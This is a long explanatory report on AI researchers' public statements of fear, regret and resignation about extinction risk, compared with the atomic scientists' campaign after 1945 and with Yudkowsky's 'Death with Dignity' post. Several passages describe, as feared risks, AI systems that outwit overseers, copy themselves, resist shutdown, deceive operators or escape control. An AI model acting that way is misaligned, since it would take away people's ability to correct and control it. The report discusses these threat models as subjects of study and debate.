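# Public Expressions of Despair by AI Safety Researchers

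## What counts as despair about AI

Since 2022, several of the best-known AI researchers have said publicly that humanity will probably not survive the technology they study or build. Some have said they regret their part in it, and some have said they have stopped planning for old age. Reporters often call such people "doomers". Physicists who built the atomic bomb set a precedent when they began warning the world about it in 1945.

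In this report, despair means losing hope that a good outcome is still within reach, whatever probability the person gives it. A researcher can think catastrophe fairly likely, be frightened, wish they had spent their career on something else, or quit a job in protest without having lost that hope, though all of these are usually called despair.

### Alignment, superintelligence and extinction

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Scripps News' *Gambling with our lives* reported that some researchers think AI has already reached superintelligence, while others think it never will.

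The fear comes from combining the two. Programmers write ordinary software as instructions, but engineers train an AI system by adjusting enormous numbers of internal values until its outputs improve. Nobody can yet tell from those values what the system will aim at. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and his host compared this with evolution, which shaped humans to survive and left them with a taste for rich food that no longer serves survival. "You don't get what you train for," Soares said. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, similarly wrote that developers can nudge AIs towards better behaviour but currently have nothing that robustly aligns them.

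A slightly wrong goal is a nuisance in a weak system, but a system that could outwit its overseers, copy itself and resist shutdown might pursue that goal at everyone's expense, and people might not get a second chance to correct it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes another route to catastrophe, in which people use AI to make weapons. It also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's conclusion that today's systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control.

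### The speakers

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky come from alignment research, and both were worried about AI long before ChatGPT. According to *TIME*'s note on Yudkowsky, published with his *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), he led research at MIRI and had worked since 2001 on aligning artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as broadly capable as a person. According to the magazine Persuasion, Soares has been in the field for over a decade, after jobs at Microsoft and Google. In 2025 the two published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

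Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to AI safety after helping to build deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks from which today's AI systems developed. Hinton had worked on neural networks since the 1980s and was a vice president at Google until 2023, according to *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*, an item in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter. Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal whose research career began in 1986. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he dates his change of mind to the months after ChatGPT came out. He had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, but revised that to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

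Jacob Coxon was little known outside AI laboratories before he quit Anthropic on 8 September 2026. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* described him as a 27-year-old Cambridge-trained mathematician. He had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a vast body of text. He told Axios he had been at Anthropic for only four months, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Two days after he posted his reasons for leaving on X, Forlini (2026), a reporter at *Fortune*, counted over 150 million views. He had a Wikipedia article within a day, as Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* noted.

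"AI safety researcher" is a loose label for this group. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, and Hinton and Bengio spent most of their careers on work other than safety. Those who built AI can sensibly regret that work, while Yudkowsky and Soares can mainly regret that their efforts fell short.

### Five things a researcher may express

A public statement about AI and extinction may express a risk estimate, a conditional warning, fear or grief, regret, or resignation. Speakers often express several of these at once and audiences infer the others, but none of them implies the next.

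A risk estimate, often called p(doom), is a person's stated probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon that the chance of AI killing all humans is "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Fortune, 2026). Hinton, whose own range is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody who offers such an estimate is "really just making a wild guess". The estimates also cover different events, since some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Axios reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, puts the probability at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, thinks doom is far less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

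An estimate of the danger from AI does not by itself imply a course of action. Hubinger said that Coxon was right about the danger but stayed in his job. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* traces their different choices to one argument, that if a lab stops, a less careful competitor takes the lead. Coxon no longer found that argument a good enough reason to stay, while Hubinger apparently does.

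A conditional warning is a claim that disaster is likely unless some named thing is done. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky wrote, "If we go ahead on this everyone will die". The title of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same form. When the writer Yascha Mounk asked what the title meant, Soares began his answer with the condition that someone builds artificial superintelligence.

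The "if" makes a large numerical difference. Write B for the event that somebody builds superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment, and D for catastrophe. Then

P(D) = P(B) × P(D | B) + P(not B) × P(D | not B).

A risk estimate gives P(D), the overall chance of catastrophe, while Yudkowsky's sentence concerns P(D | B), the chance of catastrophe if the building goes ahead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone puts P(D | B) at 95%, but sees only a 20% chance that anyone builds the thing in time to matter and a 1% chance of catastrophe otherwise. Their overall estimate is 0.19 + 0.008, or about 20%, which is the top of Hinton's range. So a person can say that everyone will die if the work continues and still expect most people to live, though a listener who misses the condition would take their overall estimate to be 95%.

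A conditional warning also doesn't require any particular feeling. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment" he expects that "we will permanently lose control of it". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that he had just joined the company's board and its safety committee. Whatever he feels about the prospect, his forecast names a remedy, and his new position might let him help provide it.

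Bengio describes fear, with some grief for a future he had taken for granted. He writes of a grandchild, then 20 months old, who is "very present in my thoughts and emotions", and says that on some days he wishes he could brush the thoughts of catastrophe away.

A person may be badly frightened of AI, though, without regretting their work on it. In his thread, Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers who sound measured in the press "express fear privately", a line that Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted in full. By his account, they keep building AI. Marks reports the same pattern from inside Anthropic, with concern rising with seniority, and says he works there in the hope of lowering the risk.

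Regret is a wish that one had not done some of one's own past work. The standard example is Hinton, who told *The New York Times* in 2023 that a part of him regretted his life's work. Bengio is a harder case. A BBC headline said he felt "lost" over his life's work, and DeepLearning.AI's *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks* reported regret. Bengio replied that he had never made the statement in the headline. He does concede that he was "wrong and short-sighted" to ignore that others could put his research to harmful use, but this admits an error without wishing the research undone. *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* records Yudkowsky saying "I consider myself to have failed". He was speaking of an attempt to start alignment research early enough, and his statement does not imply that he wished he had never tried.

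Hinton's regret did not lead him to give up either. He left Google so that he could speak about the risks. Bengio likewise told the BBC, "You could say I feel lost. But you have to keep going". News Sniffer, a site that keeps successive versions of news stories, preserves the wording.

Resignation is acceptance of defeat, and clear public examples are scarce. In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an article for *The Atlantic*, Wong (2025) found Soares and others drifting towards "a sort of fatalism" and quoted Soares on technical safeguards: "We've run out of time". Soares was expressing resignation about technical safeguards, but a month later, in a conversation published as *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), he argued that the United States, China and other countries should act together to stop superintelligence. His institute had already written in its April newsletter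 (MIRI, 2024) that it had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and, relatively speaking, more hopeful about international agreements to halt the most advanced AI development.

Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post of April 2022 comes closer to a general surrender, at least in tone, but even there he asked people to keep raising humanity's log odds of survival. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% increases the log odds about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%, because both roughly double the odds. Someone who thinks survival very unlikely can therefore still consider a small improvement worth a great deal of work.

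*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on the same forum, granted for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival. But it rejected the attitude Yudkowsky recommended, arguing that thinking in terms of dying was demotivating and would make the log odds worse. Two people can therefore share a very bleak estimate and the same goal and still disagree about which attitude to take. This is consistent with many philosophical accounts of hope, which require only that the hoped-for thing be possible.

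### Resignation, despair and the messages people hear

"Resignation" can also mean leaving a job, and the coverage of September 2026 often uses it that way. Axios wrote of Coxon's "resignation post", and Coxon wrote that he had resigned. From here on, this report uses the word only to mean acceptance of defeat. Except in quotations, the report describes people who leave their jobs as quitting or departing.

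Coxon's case fits only one of the two senses. He quit, and he said he did not believe the industry was on course to stop a global race. But he also proposed, as International Business Times reported, "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", which he would have had little reason to do if he had accepted defeat.

Despair lies somewhere between a bleak estimate and resignation. The best evidence of it is that a speaker no longer names any action they think could work. Yampolskiy's 99.99% estimate of catastrophe makes despair likely but doesn't prove it, and someone who estimates 20% may despair if nothing seems able to lower the risk. Despair need not end in resignation, because duty, habit or loyalty to colleagues sometimes keeps people working on what they believe is a lost cause.

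Two further terms describe messages, regardless of the sender's state of mind. A fear appeal describes a threat in order to change behaviour. A fatalistic message says that nobody can prevent the bad outcome any longer. Yudkowsky's *TIME* article was a fear appeal that called for shutting the work down. His sentence about everyone dying would be fatalistic without its first clause. A proposed remedy can also fail to reach the audience. Forlini complained that Coxon had failed to say what people were supposed to do, although Mint reported that he had called for coordination between companies and perhaps a pause.

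### The cases in order

- **1945–47:** Physicists who worked on the atomic bomb campaign in public for its control, and in 1947 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* introduces its Doomsday Clock.
- **April 2022:** Yudkowsky publishes the "Death with Dignity" post.
- **March 2023:** *TIME* publishes Yudkowsky's call to shut down advanced AI development.
- **May 2023:** Hinton leaves Google and voices regret; at the end of the month the BBC reports that Bengio feels "lost".
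- **August 2025:** *The Atlantic* publishes Wong's article on the growing gloom of Soares and others.
- **September 2025:** Yudkowsky and Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- **September 2026:** Coxon quits Anthropic, and Hubinger publicly backs his warning.

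## The atomic scientists after 1945

For about five years after 1945, long before researchers publicly expressed fears about AI, the physicists who had built the atomic bomb told a mass audience that their work might destroy civilisation. They had a definite plan for what the public's alarm should achieve, and historians have since had time to judge how well the plan worked.

### From private warnings to public ones

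Many scientists on the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build the atomic bomb, had joined because Germany might get one first. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) describes how the mood changed after the war turned in the Allies' favour in 1943. As the danger from Germany receded, and before the bomb was built, many began to fear for the post-war world instead.

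A committee of scientists in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, finished a report on 11 June 1945 that warned of an arms race and advised against a surprise atomic attack on Japan. Franck went to Washington to deliver it to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, but the government did not follow the advice. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had helped to write the report, remembered "a kind of soundproof wall" around the scientists. They could write to Washington, he said, but they never got any reaction.

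Two months later the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the scientists could speak openly about the weapon. By the end of the year Rabinowitch was co-editing the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a new journal in which the Chicago group could address the public directly.

### Oppenheimer's guilt

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb, met President Truman in the Oval Office on 25 October 1945. He wanted some form of international regulation. Truman asked him when the Soviet Union would have a bomb, and when Oppenheimer said he did not know, Truman answered, "Never." At some point Oppenheimer mentioned blood on somebody's hands.

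Much of what people now repeat about Oppenheimer's exchange with Truman is unreliable. Contingent Magazine's *Blood on Our Hands* (2023) traced the story to its sources, and the two best are from 1946. About six months after the meeting, Truman complained in a memo of a "cry baby" scientist who had wrung his hands and told him they had blood on them. That December he told the story to the new Atomic Energy Commission, whose chairman, David Lilienthal, wrote it down the same night. In this version Truman had answered that the blood was on his own hands, "to let me worry about that". The handkerchief that Truman supposedly offered Oppenheimer appears only in much later accounts. Dean Acheson, later Truman's Secretary of State, claimed in 1969 to have been in the room, but Truman's appointment calendar lists only Oppenheimer and the Secretary of War. A version that drew 1.7 million views on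 Twitter in 2023 had been translated from English into French and back, which turned Truman's "sniveling" into "weepiness".

It is not certain that Oppenheimer confessed any guilt of his own to Truman. In Truman's account, Oppenheimer said "I have blood on my hands". A biographer who interviewed Oppenheimer gives the words as "I feel we have blood on our hands", and a third version, from the physicist Ralph Lapp, attributes the feeling to some atomic scientists. An article in Contingent Magazine suggests that Oppenheimer could easily have been describing his colleagues' feelings and that Truman heard a personal confession.

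The same article suggests that Truman was really annoyed about credit, since a man who takes the guilt for the bomb also takes some of the credit for it. The mathematician John von Neumann, another veteran of the project, reportedly jibed that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. This is a weak argument against any particular person, because someone can feel real guilt and also enjoy having been important, and the jibe gives no way to tell how much they feel of each.

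It also doesn't fit Oppenheimer's most famous statement very well. In a 1947 lecture, published as *Physics in the Contemporary World* (Oppenheimer, 1948), he said that "the physicists have known sin; and this is a knowledge which they cannot lose". He was speaking of the whole profession. He thought radar had done more than the bomb to decide the war, but doubted that work on radar alone would have troubled physicists so deeply. He said the physics behind the bomb had come "straight out of our laboratories and our journals", and that physicists had suggested the weapon, supported it and largely achieved it.

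Later in the lecture he said he would not argue against scientists taking responsibility for the fruits of their work, but he thought the effort had been ineffective in the past and would be again. He said it amounted to little more than telling learned people to be "properly uncomfortable". He held that a scientist's true responsibility was to the integrity of the science. Time's *Science* pages quoted the line about sin and also reported that Oppenheimer did not want research to stop, but people remember the line about sin.

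Oppenheimer did not say in the lecture that he wished he had not done the work. In 1965 he explained that he had meant the sin of pride, "the pride of thinking we knew what was good for man", which is closer to regretting an attitude than to regretting the bomb. But he was bleak about the future. In *Atomic Weapons and American Policy* (Oppenheimer, 1953), he wondered how the bomb would look in the light of history, "if indeed there is to be history".

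### Harold Urey and the plan to frighten people

Harold Urey spoke mostly of fear. He was a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who had run the Manhattan Project's work on separating uranium isotopes at Columbia University. In January 1946, he told readers of *Collier's*, a mass-circulation magazine, "I write this to frighten you." He called himself "a frightened man" and said every scientist he knew was frightened too.

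Distillations' biographical article *Harold C. Urey* leaves little doubt that Urey's fear was sincere. The pressure of war work had brought him close to a breakdown before any atomic bomb was dropped. Afterwards he put his research aside, travelled the country arguing for a world government to control atomic weapons, and served as vice-chairman of the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists under Albert Einstein. He told reporters that the fear disturbed him in his work and that "I feel better if I try to do something about it". The campaign was therefore partly a way for the campaigners to relieve their own dread, which is some reason to doubt that they always judged its methods calmly.

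According to the historian Paul Boyer in *Fallout* (1998), the scientists saw that Hiroshima had already frightened Americans and deliberately set out to prolong and deepen the fear by describing what an atomic bomb would do to their audience's own cities. Their speeches, articles and broadcasts invariably ended by offering international control of atomic energy as the way out. The scientists calculated that enough frightened voters would then demand that their leaders negotiate it.

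Among themselves, the activists were candid about using fear. One Manhattan Project veteran remarked in November 1945 that only "the preaching of doom" could rally the public, and the office manager of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago advised a speaker to "scare them a little". The press helped spread the fear. "Mist of Death over New York", a 1947 *Reader's Digest* article, described an imaginary explosion that left 389,101 New Yorkers dead or missing within six weeks. That May, one of the magazine's editors asked Oppenheimer to help with a similar piece. The editor wanted it to be as sensational as the facts allowed, and by facts he meant those "which are true or which could be true". A Chicago radio station broadcast an imaginary attack after which troops closed the city with the bodies still in it.

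*One World or None* (1946), a book of essays by leading scientists, carried the same message, and its title was itself a warning. A year later the *Bulletin* put a clock on its cover, set by its own count at seven minutes to midnight. *Time*'s *Magazines* column gave the first setting as eight minutes and wrote that the clock face "was intended to scare the world." After the first Soviet hydrogen bomb, the hands stood at two minutes to midnight. When the danger seemed to ease, the editors moved them back to twelve minutes to midnight, and by then the clock had shrunk to an inconspicuous size.

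In the spring of 1946 a group working for the State Department under Acheson and Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would carry out dangerous atomic work itself, including producing bomb material. Governments would then be partners and have less reason to deceive inspectors.

Some sympathetic people thought fear was the wrong tool. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted more emphasis on what cooperation could achieve. The New York minister Harry Emerson Fosdick preached that nobody "was ever yet frightened into real brotherhood or peace". Lewis Mumford, a cultural critic himself alarmed about the bomb, observed in 1946 that the louder the warnings became, the harder they were to hear. In the summer of 1947 Lilienthal, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, complained that the public had lived on horror stories for two years. Boyer notes that Lilienthal's position gave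 him tactical reasons to prefer cheerful news, but Lilienthal's objection that fear "can never be depended upon to produce good" does not depend on his motives.

### What Americans thought in 1946

Mumford was guessing at the public's reaction, but a committee of the Social Science Research Council, an American research body, had set out to measure it. A sub-committee chaired by the sociologist Leonard Cottrell planned the surveys, with money from the Carnegie Corporation and the Rockefeller Foundation. The researchers surveyed people in June 1946, before the United States tested atomic bombs on ships at Bikini Atoll, and in August, after the tests. They combined ordinary polling with more intensive interviews in which people explained their answers.

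*Public reaction to the atomic bomb and world affairs* (Crutchfield, Campbell and colleagues, 1947) reported the two kinds of survey separately, in 310 pages. Cottrell and Eberhart turned the research into a book, *American opinion on world affairs in the atomic age* (1948). Sylvia Eberhart had already summarised the interviews for the *Bulletin*, whose readers included the scientists who had been frightening the public.

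Eberhart (1947) reported that 98% of people had heard of the atomic bomb, including people who had never heard of the United Nations, and that few doubted its power. Yet half of those interviewed said they were not worried about it at all, many others were worried very little, and only a quarter admitted to being worried.

Only one in seven of the people who weren't worried argued that the bomb posed no threat, and only about 1% of everyone surveyed thought its dangers were exaggerated. Most of the unworried accepted, openly or by implication, that the bomb was dangerous. Some were busy, some saw no use in worrying about something they couldn't help, and some thought it was a matter for the government and the scientists. One respondent, who was picking apples at a dollar a bushel, said, "Let it come." Another compared the situation to living in an earthquake zone, where it would do no good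 to go to bed worrying every night.

Some people took comfort from the horror, reasoning that no government would dare to start a war if the bomb was so terrible and retaliation so certain. Others remarked that you wouldn't know it if one hit. The scientists had stressed the bomb's power in order to alarm people, but it reassured part of their audience.

The scientists' remedy, international control of the bomb, fared worse. A third of the public could not say what the United Nations was for, even in terms as vague as working for peace. The rest overwhelmingly opposed letting it control the bomb, mostly because they thought this meant giving the secret to foreign countries, though many had just said that other countries would have the bomb fairly soon anyway. Well over a third expected the United States to find a defence before that happened, while only a quarter agreed with the scientists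 that there was none. People argued that scientists who could invent the bomb could also invent a defence against it, so the prestige that won the physicists an audience also made their warning easier to dismiss.

The surveys do not show that the warnings caused the indifference. Americans had other things on their minds from the start. When Gallup asked in October 1945 for the most important problem of the coming year, 42% said jobs and 2% said food shortages, which still ranked above controlling the atomic bomb. The surveys also came about a year into the campaign, before some of its most lurid productions, and had no comparison group that had heard no warnings. Isolating the effect of a frightening message takes an experiment, which psychologists attempted later. But the surveys show that people could believe the scientists about the danger without worrying about it or supporting their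 proposed remedy.

### Civilian control, then an arms race

The scientists won one fight at home. Late in 1945 they opposed the May-Johnson bill, then before Congress, because its emphasis on secrecy seemed to them to treat the atom mainly as a weapon. Time described "a parade of scientists" testifying against it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead gave control to a civilian commission, though it also kept strict secrecy. Boyer says only that the Act "created the appearance" of civilian control, and he considers it practically all that the campaign achieved.

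Negotiations over international control of atomic weapons failed. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed as his negotiator, presented an American plan to the United Nations. He had added penalties for cheating that no country could veto. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted existing American bombs banned first, and neither side gave way. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb. Time quoted Urey, speaking for the scientists: "We were never so sorry in our lives that we were so right." In January 1950 Truman approved work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, and the public overwhelmingly supported him.

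By then Urey had changed his mind about the remedy and thought the United States must keep nuclear superiority. Distillations describes him in early 1947 as worn out and unable to sleep, with his doctors ordering him to give up outside activities, while congressional investigators and the FBI took an interest in his talk of world government. *An Open Letter to Dr. Harold C. Urey*, sent from Los Angeles in August 1946, had already attacked him for writing that the country might have to wage a deliberate war of world conquest to stop others from developing atomic weapons. In a radio script for the Chicago station WBBM, Holles reported that the Atomic Scientists of Chicago were also frightened by talk of a "preventative" war on Russia, which they did not believe America could win.

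The same fear led people to very different conclusions. A person convinced that atomic war would end everything, and that the other side would not agree to controls, may decide that safety lies in having more bombs or in striking first. The description of the danger supports these conclusions about as well as it supports a treaty.

Rabinowitch wrote in the *Bulletin* of January 1951, as Boyer quotes him, that scientists had tried "to frighten men into rationality" and had frightened many "into abject fear or blind hatred". He considered the public "half-educated" because it had learned how terrible the bomb was, but not that negotiation offered the best way out. Boyer goes further and traces both the arms race and the anti-Soviet mood of the early Cold War to the terror the scientists had cultivated.

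That last claim is too strong. The Soviet Union was already working on a bomb, and American public opinion could not have made Stalin accept inspectors. Boyer lists Soviet policy and anti-Communist hysteria among the causes of the scientists' loss of influence. Others explain the collapse without the fear campaign. Smithsonian Magazine's *Atomic Energy Campaign* (2023) blames disagreement and disorganisation among the scientists, and Physics World's *Atomic secrets and the red scare* describes scientists who retreated from public positions under anti-Communist pressure and negotiated behind closed doors, with limited success. When Leo Szilard and others spoke on the radio about the radiation that hydrogen bombs might release, physicists quoted in Time's *Science* pages made the opposite complaint to Rabinowitch's, charging that the alarmists were frightening Americans into dangerous concessions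 to Russia. Rabinowitch's judgement is more modest than Boyer's and better fits the 1946 surveys, which found that the public knew the danger but misunderstood the remedy.

Boyer's account is also more complicated than a slide from fear into apathy. By 1947 many of the scientists were exhausted and drifting back to their laboratories, but the public was not apathetic in 1950, when it rallied behind the hydrogen bomb. Fear returned in the mid-1950s, when people learned that fallout from weapons tests was getting into milk and children's teeth. This time it helped produce the 1963 test ban treaty, under which the Americans, Soviets and British moved their tests underground. Activists could point to a harm already under way and ask for one limited measure to reduce it. Observers complained of nuclear apathy mostly after the ban.

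### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI researchers have themselves drawn the parallel with the atomic scientists. In May 2023 Hinton, Bengio and the heads of several leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In the *New York Times* interview that month in which he voiced regret, Hinton said he no longer justified working on a dangerous technology by paraphrasing Oppenheimer, who said that when something is "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it.

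The atomic scientists and AI safety researchers are alike in several ways. Oppenheimer and Hinton both drew authority from having helped make the thing they warned about. *One World or None* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* both give conditional warnings and propose an international agreement as the way to avoid disaster. Soares's call for the United States and China to act together faces the same difficulty Urey met in 1947, since American voters can pressure only one of the governments involved. A listener who hears about extinction from AI and concludes that somebody else must be dealing with it is behaving much as Eberhart's respondents did.

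By the summer of 1946, almost every American knew what the atomic bomb had done to two cities, and hardly anyone thought the danger exaggerated, so the scientists could spend their time arguing about what to do. Extinction from AI is a forecast that researchers as eminent as LeCun reject, so anyone who warns of it has to show that the danger is real before proposing a remedy. Oppenheimer, or whichever colleagues he was speaking for, also felt guilty about people who were already dead, whereas Hinton will have far less to regret if his fears turn out to be mistaken.

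The Franck committee of June 1945 is a fairer comparison, because the bomb's consequences were then still a forecast by insiders. The forecast of an arms race came true within about four years. The larger prediction that followed was "one world or none", but eighty years later there is no world government, and there has been no nuclear war since Nagasaki. A sceptic about AI can fairly cite this as a case in which brilliant people, frightened by their own work, told the public to expect one of two outcomes, neither of which has happened.

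Part of the usual explanation for the long nuclear peace, which Eberhart's respondents also gave, is that governments don't start wars when they expect to be destroyed in return. Someone who fears superintelligence could reasonably reply that this works between parties who can be hurt and who control their weapons, but offers little protection against an AI system that has escaped everyone's control, including its owner's.

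Hinton also said in the *Times* interview that companies or governments could work on AI in secret, whereas other countries have some way of knowing who is building nuclear weapons. This may overstate the problem, because the largest AI systems need enormous data centres that are hard to hide. But the authority proposed in 1946 would have had mines and plants to take charge of, and countries still failed to agree on it.

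## Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post of 2022

On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers argue about their work. Unlike the atomic scientists' warnings, his post offered no way out. He wrote that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve alignment, or even put up much of a fight. Since survival was "unattainable", he suggested that people work instead on helping humanity die with slightly more dignity. The post drew more than 500 comments, and some readers couldn't tell whether he meant it.

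### Why he thought survival was out of reach

Yudkowsky began by saying that his own institute, MIRI, had not solved alignment and knew it. He gave Paul Christiano's proposals no chance of working in practice. He had more respect for Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, but not much more hope for his results. He imagined Olah's methods one day letting somebody at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, warn management that a new system might be planning to deceive its operators. Management would ask what to do and nobody would know, because spotting a dangerous plan in one system doesn't teach anyone how to build a system without one. The managers would then find reasonable grounds for carrying on: the warning was uncertain, competitors were close behind, and stopping would achieve nothing if the pessimists were right.

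Yudkowsky didn't think better persuasion would change this. He wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both understood the danger and backed off, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

His pessimism therefore depends on both a technical claim and a claim about competition. A reliable method of alignment would make the race between laboratories much less deadly, and an agreement to stop racing would give researchers time to look for such a method.

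Some researchers have since become much more hopeful about solving alignment. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reported in 2026 that Adrià Garriga-Alonso had quit his AI safety job because he expected current methods to be enough. It also reported that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, had cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Yudkowsky was talking about systems far more capable than any yet built, so neither man's optimism refutes him, and the same article judged some of the biggest problems far from solved. But "obvious" was too strong a word for his forecast, given how much informed people could revise their views in four years.

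### What he meant by dignity

Yudkowsky was trying to motivate people who accepted his forecast and so had little reason to keep working, since doubling humanity's chances would only take them "from 0% to 0%". He suggested caring about how humanity loses. Even if everyone died either way, he thought it would look better on humanity's tombstone if researchers had warned the people in charge, who went ahead anyway for reasons that sounded sensible, than if nobody had seen the danger coming. He judged MIRI's failure the same way. In his view, somebody had to make a serious attempt at alignment in case that was all it took, and he would have found it sadder to die without knowing whether it was.

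He also had a practical reason, which he called the real subtext. He said his picture of the future was bound to be wrong somewhere, and if an error happened to make the problem easier, only people who had prepared could take advantage of this "miracle". Work that made humanity's death more dignified was also a way to prepare. He immediately discouraged readers from counting on a miracle, pointing out that when an engineer is badly wrong about rocketry, the rocket usually blows up sooner than expected rather than flying as planned on half the fuel.

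### His rules for people who agree with him

Much of the post consists of Yudkowsky's answers to his own questions, and most of these answers are about how not to behave.

An imagined questioner in the post has a clever scheme for saving the world that will almost certainly fail, and asks why not act as though it will succeed, since everyone is dead anyway if it fails. Yudkowsky answered that people who reason like this seldom do it only once. They go on to assume away other unwelcome facts and lose count of their assumptions. To use invented numbers, somebody who relies on three separate assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true, is doing work that matters in one possible world out of a thousand. He added that plans in an unfamiliar and unforgiving field fail far more often than they seem likely to, and he gave no chance to a scheme that its inventor thought had a 40% chance. Such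 schemes, he argued, also take people and money from those who are working on the situation as it really appears to be.

Yudkowsky told readers not to run through the streets wailing. If they had to break down, they should do it in private or with a trusted friend, because otherwise the public would come to associate belief in the danger with people who can't control themselves. He also told them not to lie, whether to keep others calm or to raise money by exaggerating how much hope there was. If decent people lied, he argued, no one could rely on what they said, and if an unexpected chance of survival appeared, the people who needed to cooperate would have no reason to believe one another.

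Yudkowsky's longest answers deal with unethical acts. Some people, he wrote, think consequentialism recommends robbing a bank to give the money to the poor, because they count the grateful poor and forget what happens to a society in which well-meaning people rob banks. He advised anyone who reasons this way to stop calculating and rely on their ordinary sense of good and bad behaviour. For everyone else, he argued that people might at least debate breaking a moral rule if doing so would really save the world, but when nothing will save it, the rule-breaker gets nothing in return. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," he wrote, and he described himself as a relatively safe person to be near while the world was ending.

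This last argument restrains only people who agree that no drastic act would work. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view of the danger but privately gives a violent plan a one-in-ten chance of success would have to be persuaded by his other arguments, that people judge such odds badly and that such plans do great harm. He partly admitted this gap. Asked about self-proclaimed fans who seemed less safe to be near, he replied that he had failed to teach them whatever it was he knew. He also said that he had kept quiet for a while to avoid alarming unstable people, and that it hadn't particularly worked.

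### Which parts were a joke

The last imagined questioner notices that the post is dated April 1 and asks whether it is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers, "Why, of course!" and then suggests that it might also be a preview of what he would have to say later, if matters became desperate enough. When the questioner asks which it is, he tells them to find out what is true.

A colleague at MIRI later explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares read and endorsed before it was posted, that only the title and that final answer were jokes. The title was a joke because believing doom is likely isn't a strategy, and neither is a way of staying motivated. The rest was sincere, though Yudkowsky was writing loosely when he put the chance of survival at 0%. Jeffrey Ladish, who soon published the reply *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, had also heard him say nearly all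 of it on other days. Yudkowsky had talked about dying with dignity many times in conversations that MIRI published in late 2021.

The colleague then addressed several possible readings of the title. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk from AI, the colleague said, and did not require its staff to think in terms of death with dignity. People who thought humanity's chances very low did hold the largest share of the decision-making weight among its research leaders, though not necessarily a majority, but not everyone on the research team put survival below 5%. In a survey from the year before, five MIRI researchers had given risk estimates of 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. The colleague warned that five answers can't show what a whole institute believes. Still, three of the five gave humanity roughly a one in three chance, which is much less bleak than the post.

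The gloom predated the post. In 2014 the *Financial Times* reported that Soares gave a 5% chance that people would program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. His estimate rose above 10% after a conference in Puerto Rico, where he was impressed by the cooperative spirit, and then fell again. The colleague guessed that Yudkowsky wrote the post when he did partly because he and Soares had gone from "really quite gloomy" to "even gloomier", and partly because they had come to think that candid conversation was one of the few things that might help.

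### Counting dignity in bits

Yudkowsky gave dignity a unit. He measured it by humanity's log odds of survival, and the logarithm he had in mind is to base 2, so the unit is the bit. If some piece of work raises the chance of survival from p to q, then

dignity gained = log₂[q / (1 − q)] − log₂[p / (1 − p)].

One bit is a doubling of the odds. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% slightly more than doubles the odds, a gain of 1.01 bits. Raising it from 50% to 51%, also one percentage point, moves the odds from even to 51 to 49. That is only about 4% better, a gain of 0.06 bits.

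| Change in the chance of survival | Gain in percentage points | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million to 2 in a million | 0.0001 | 1.00 |
| 1% to 2% | 1 | 1.01 |
| 50% to 51% | 1 | 0.06 |
| 50% to 66.7% | 16.7 | 1.00 |

A chance of exactly zero has no log odds, so "from 0% to 0%" only makes sense if both figures are very small numbers rounded down.

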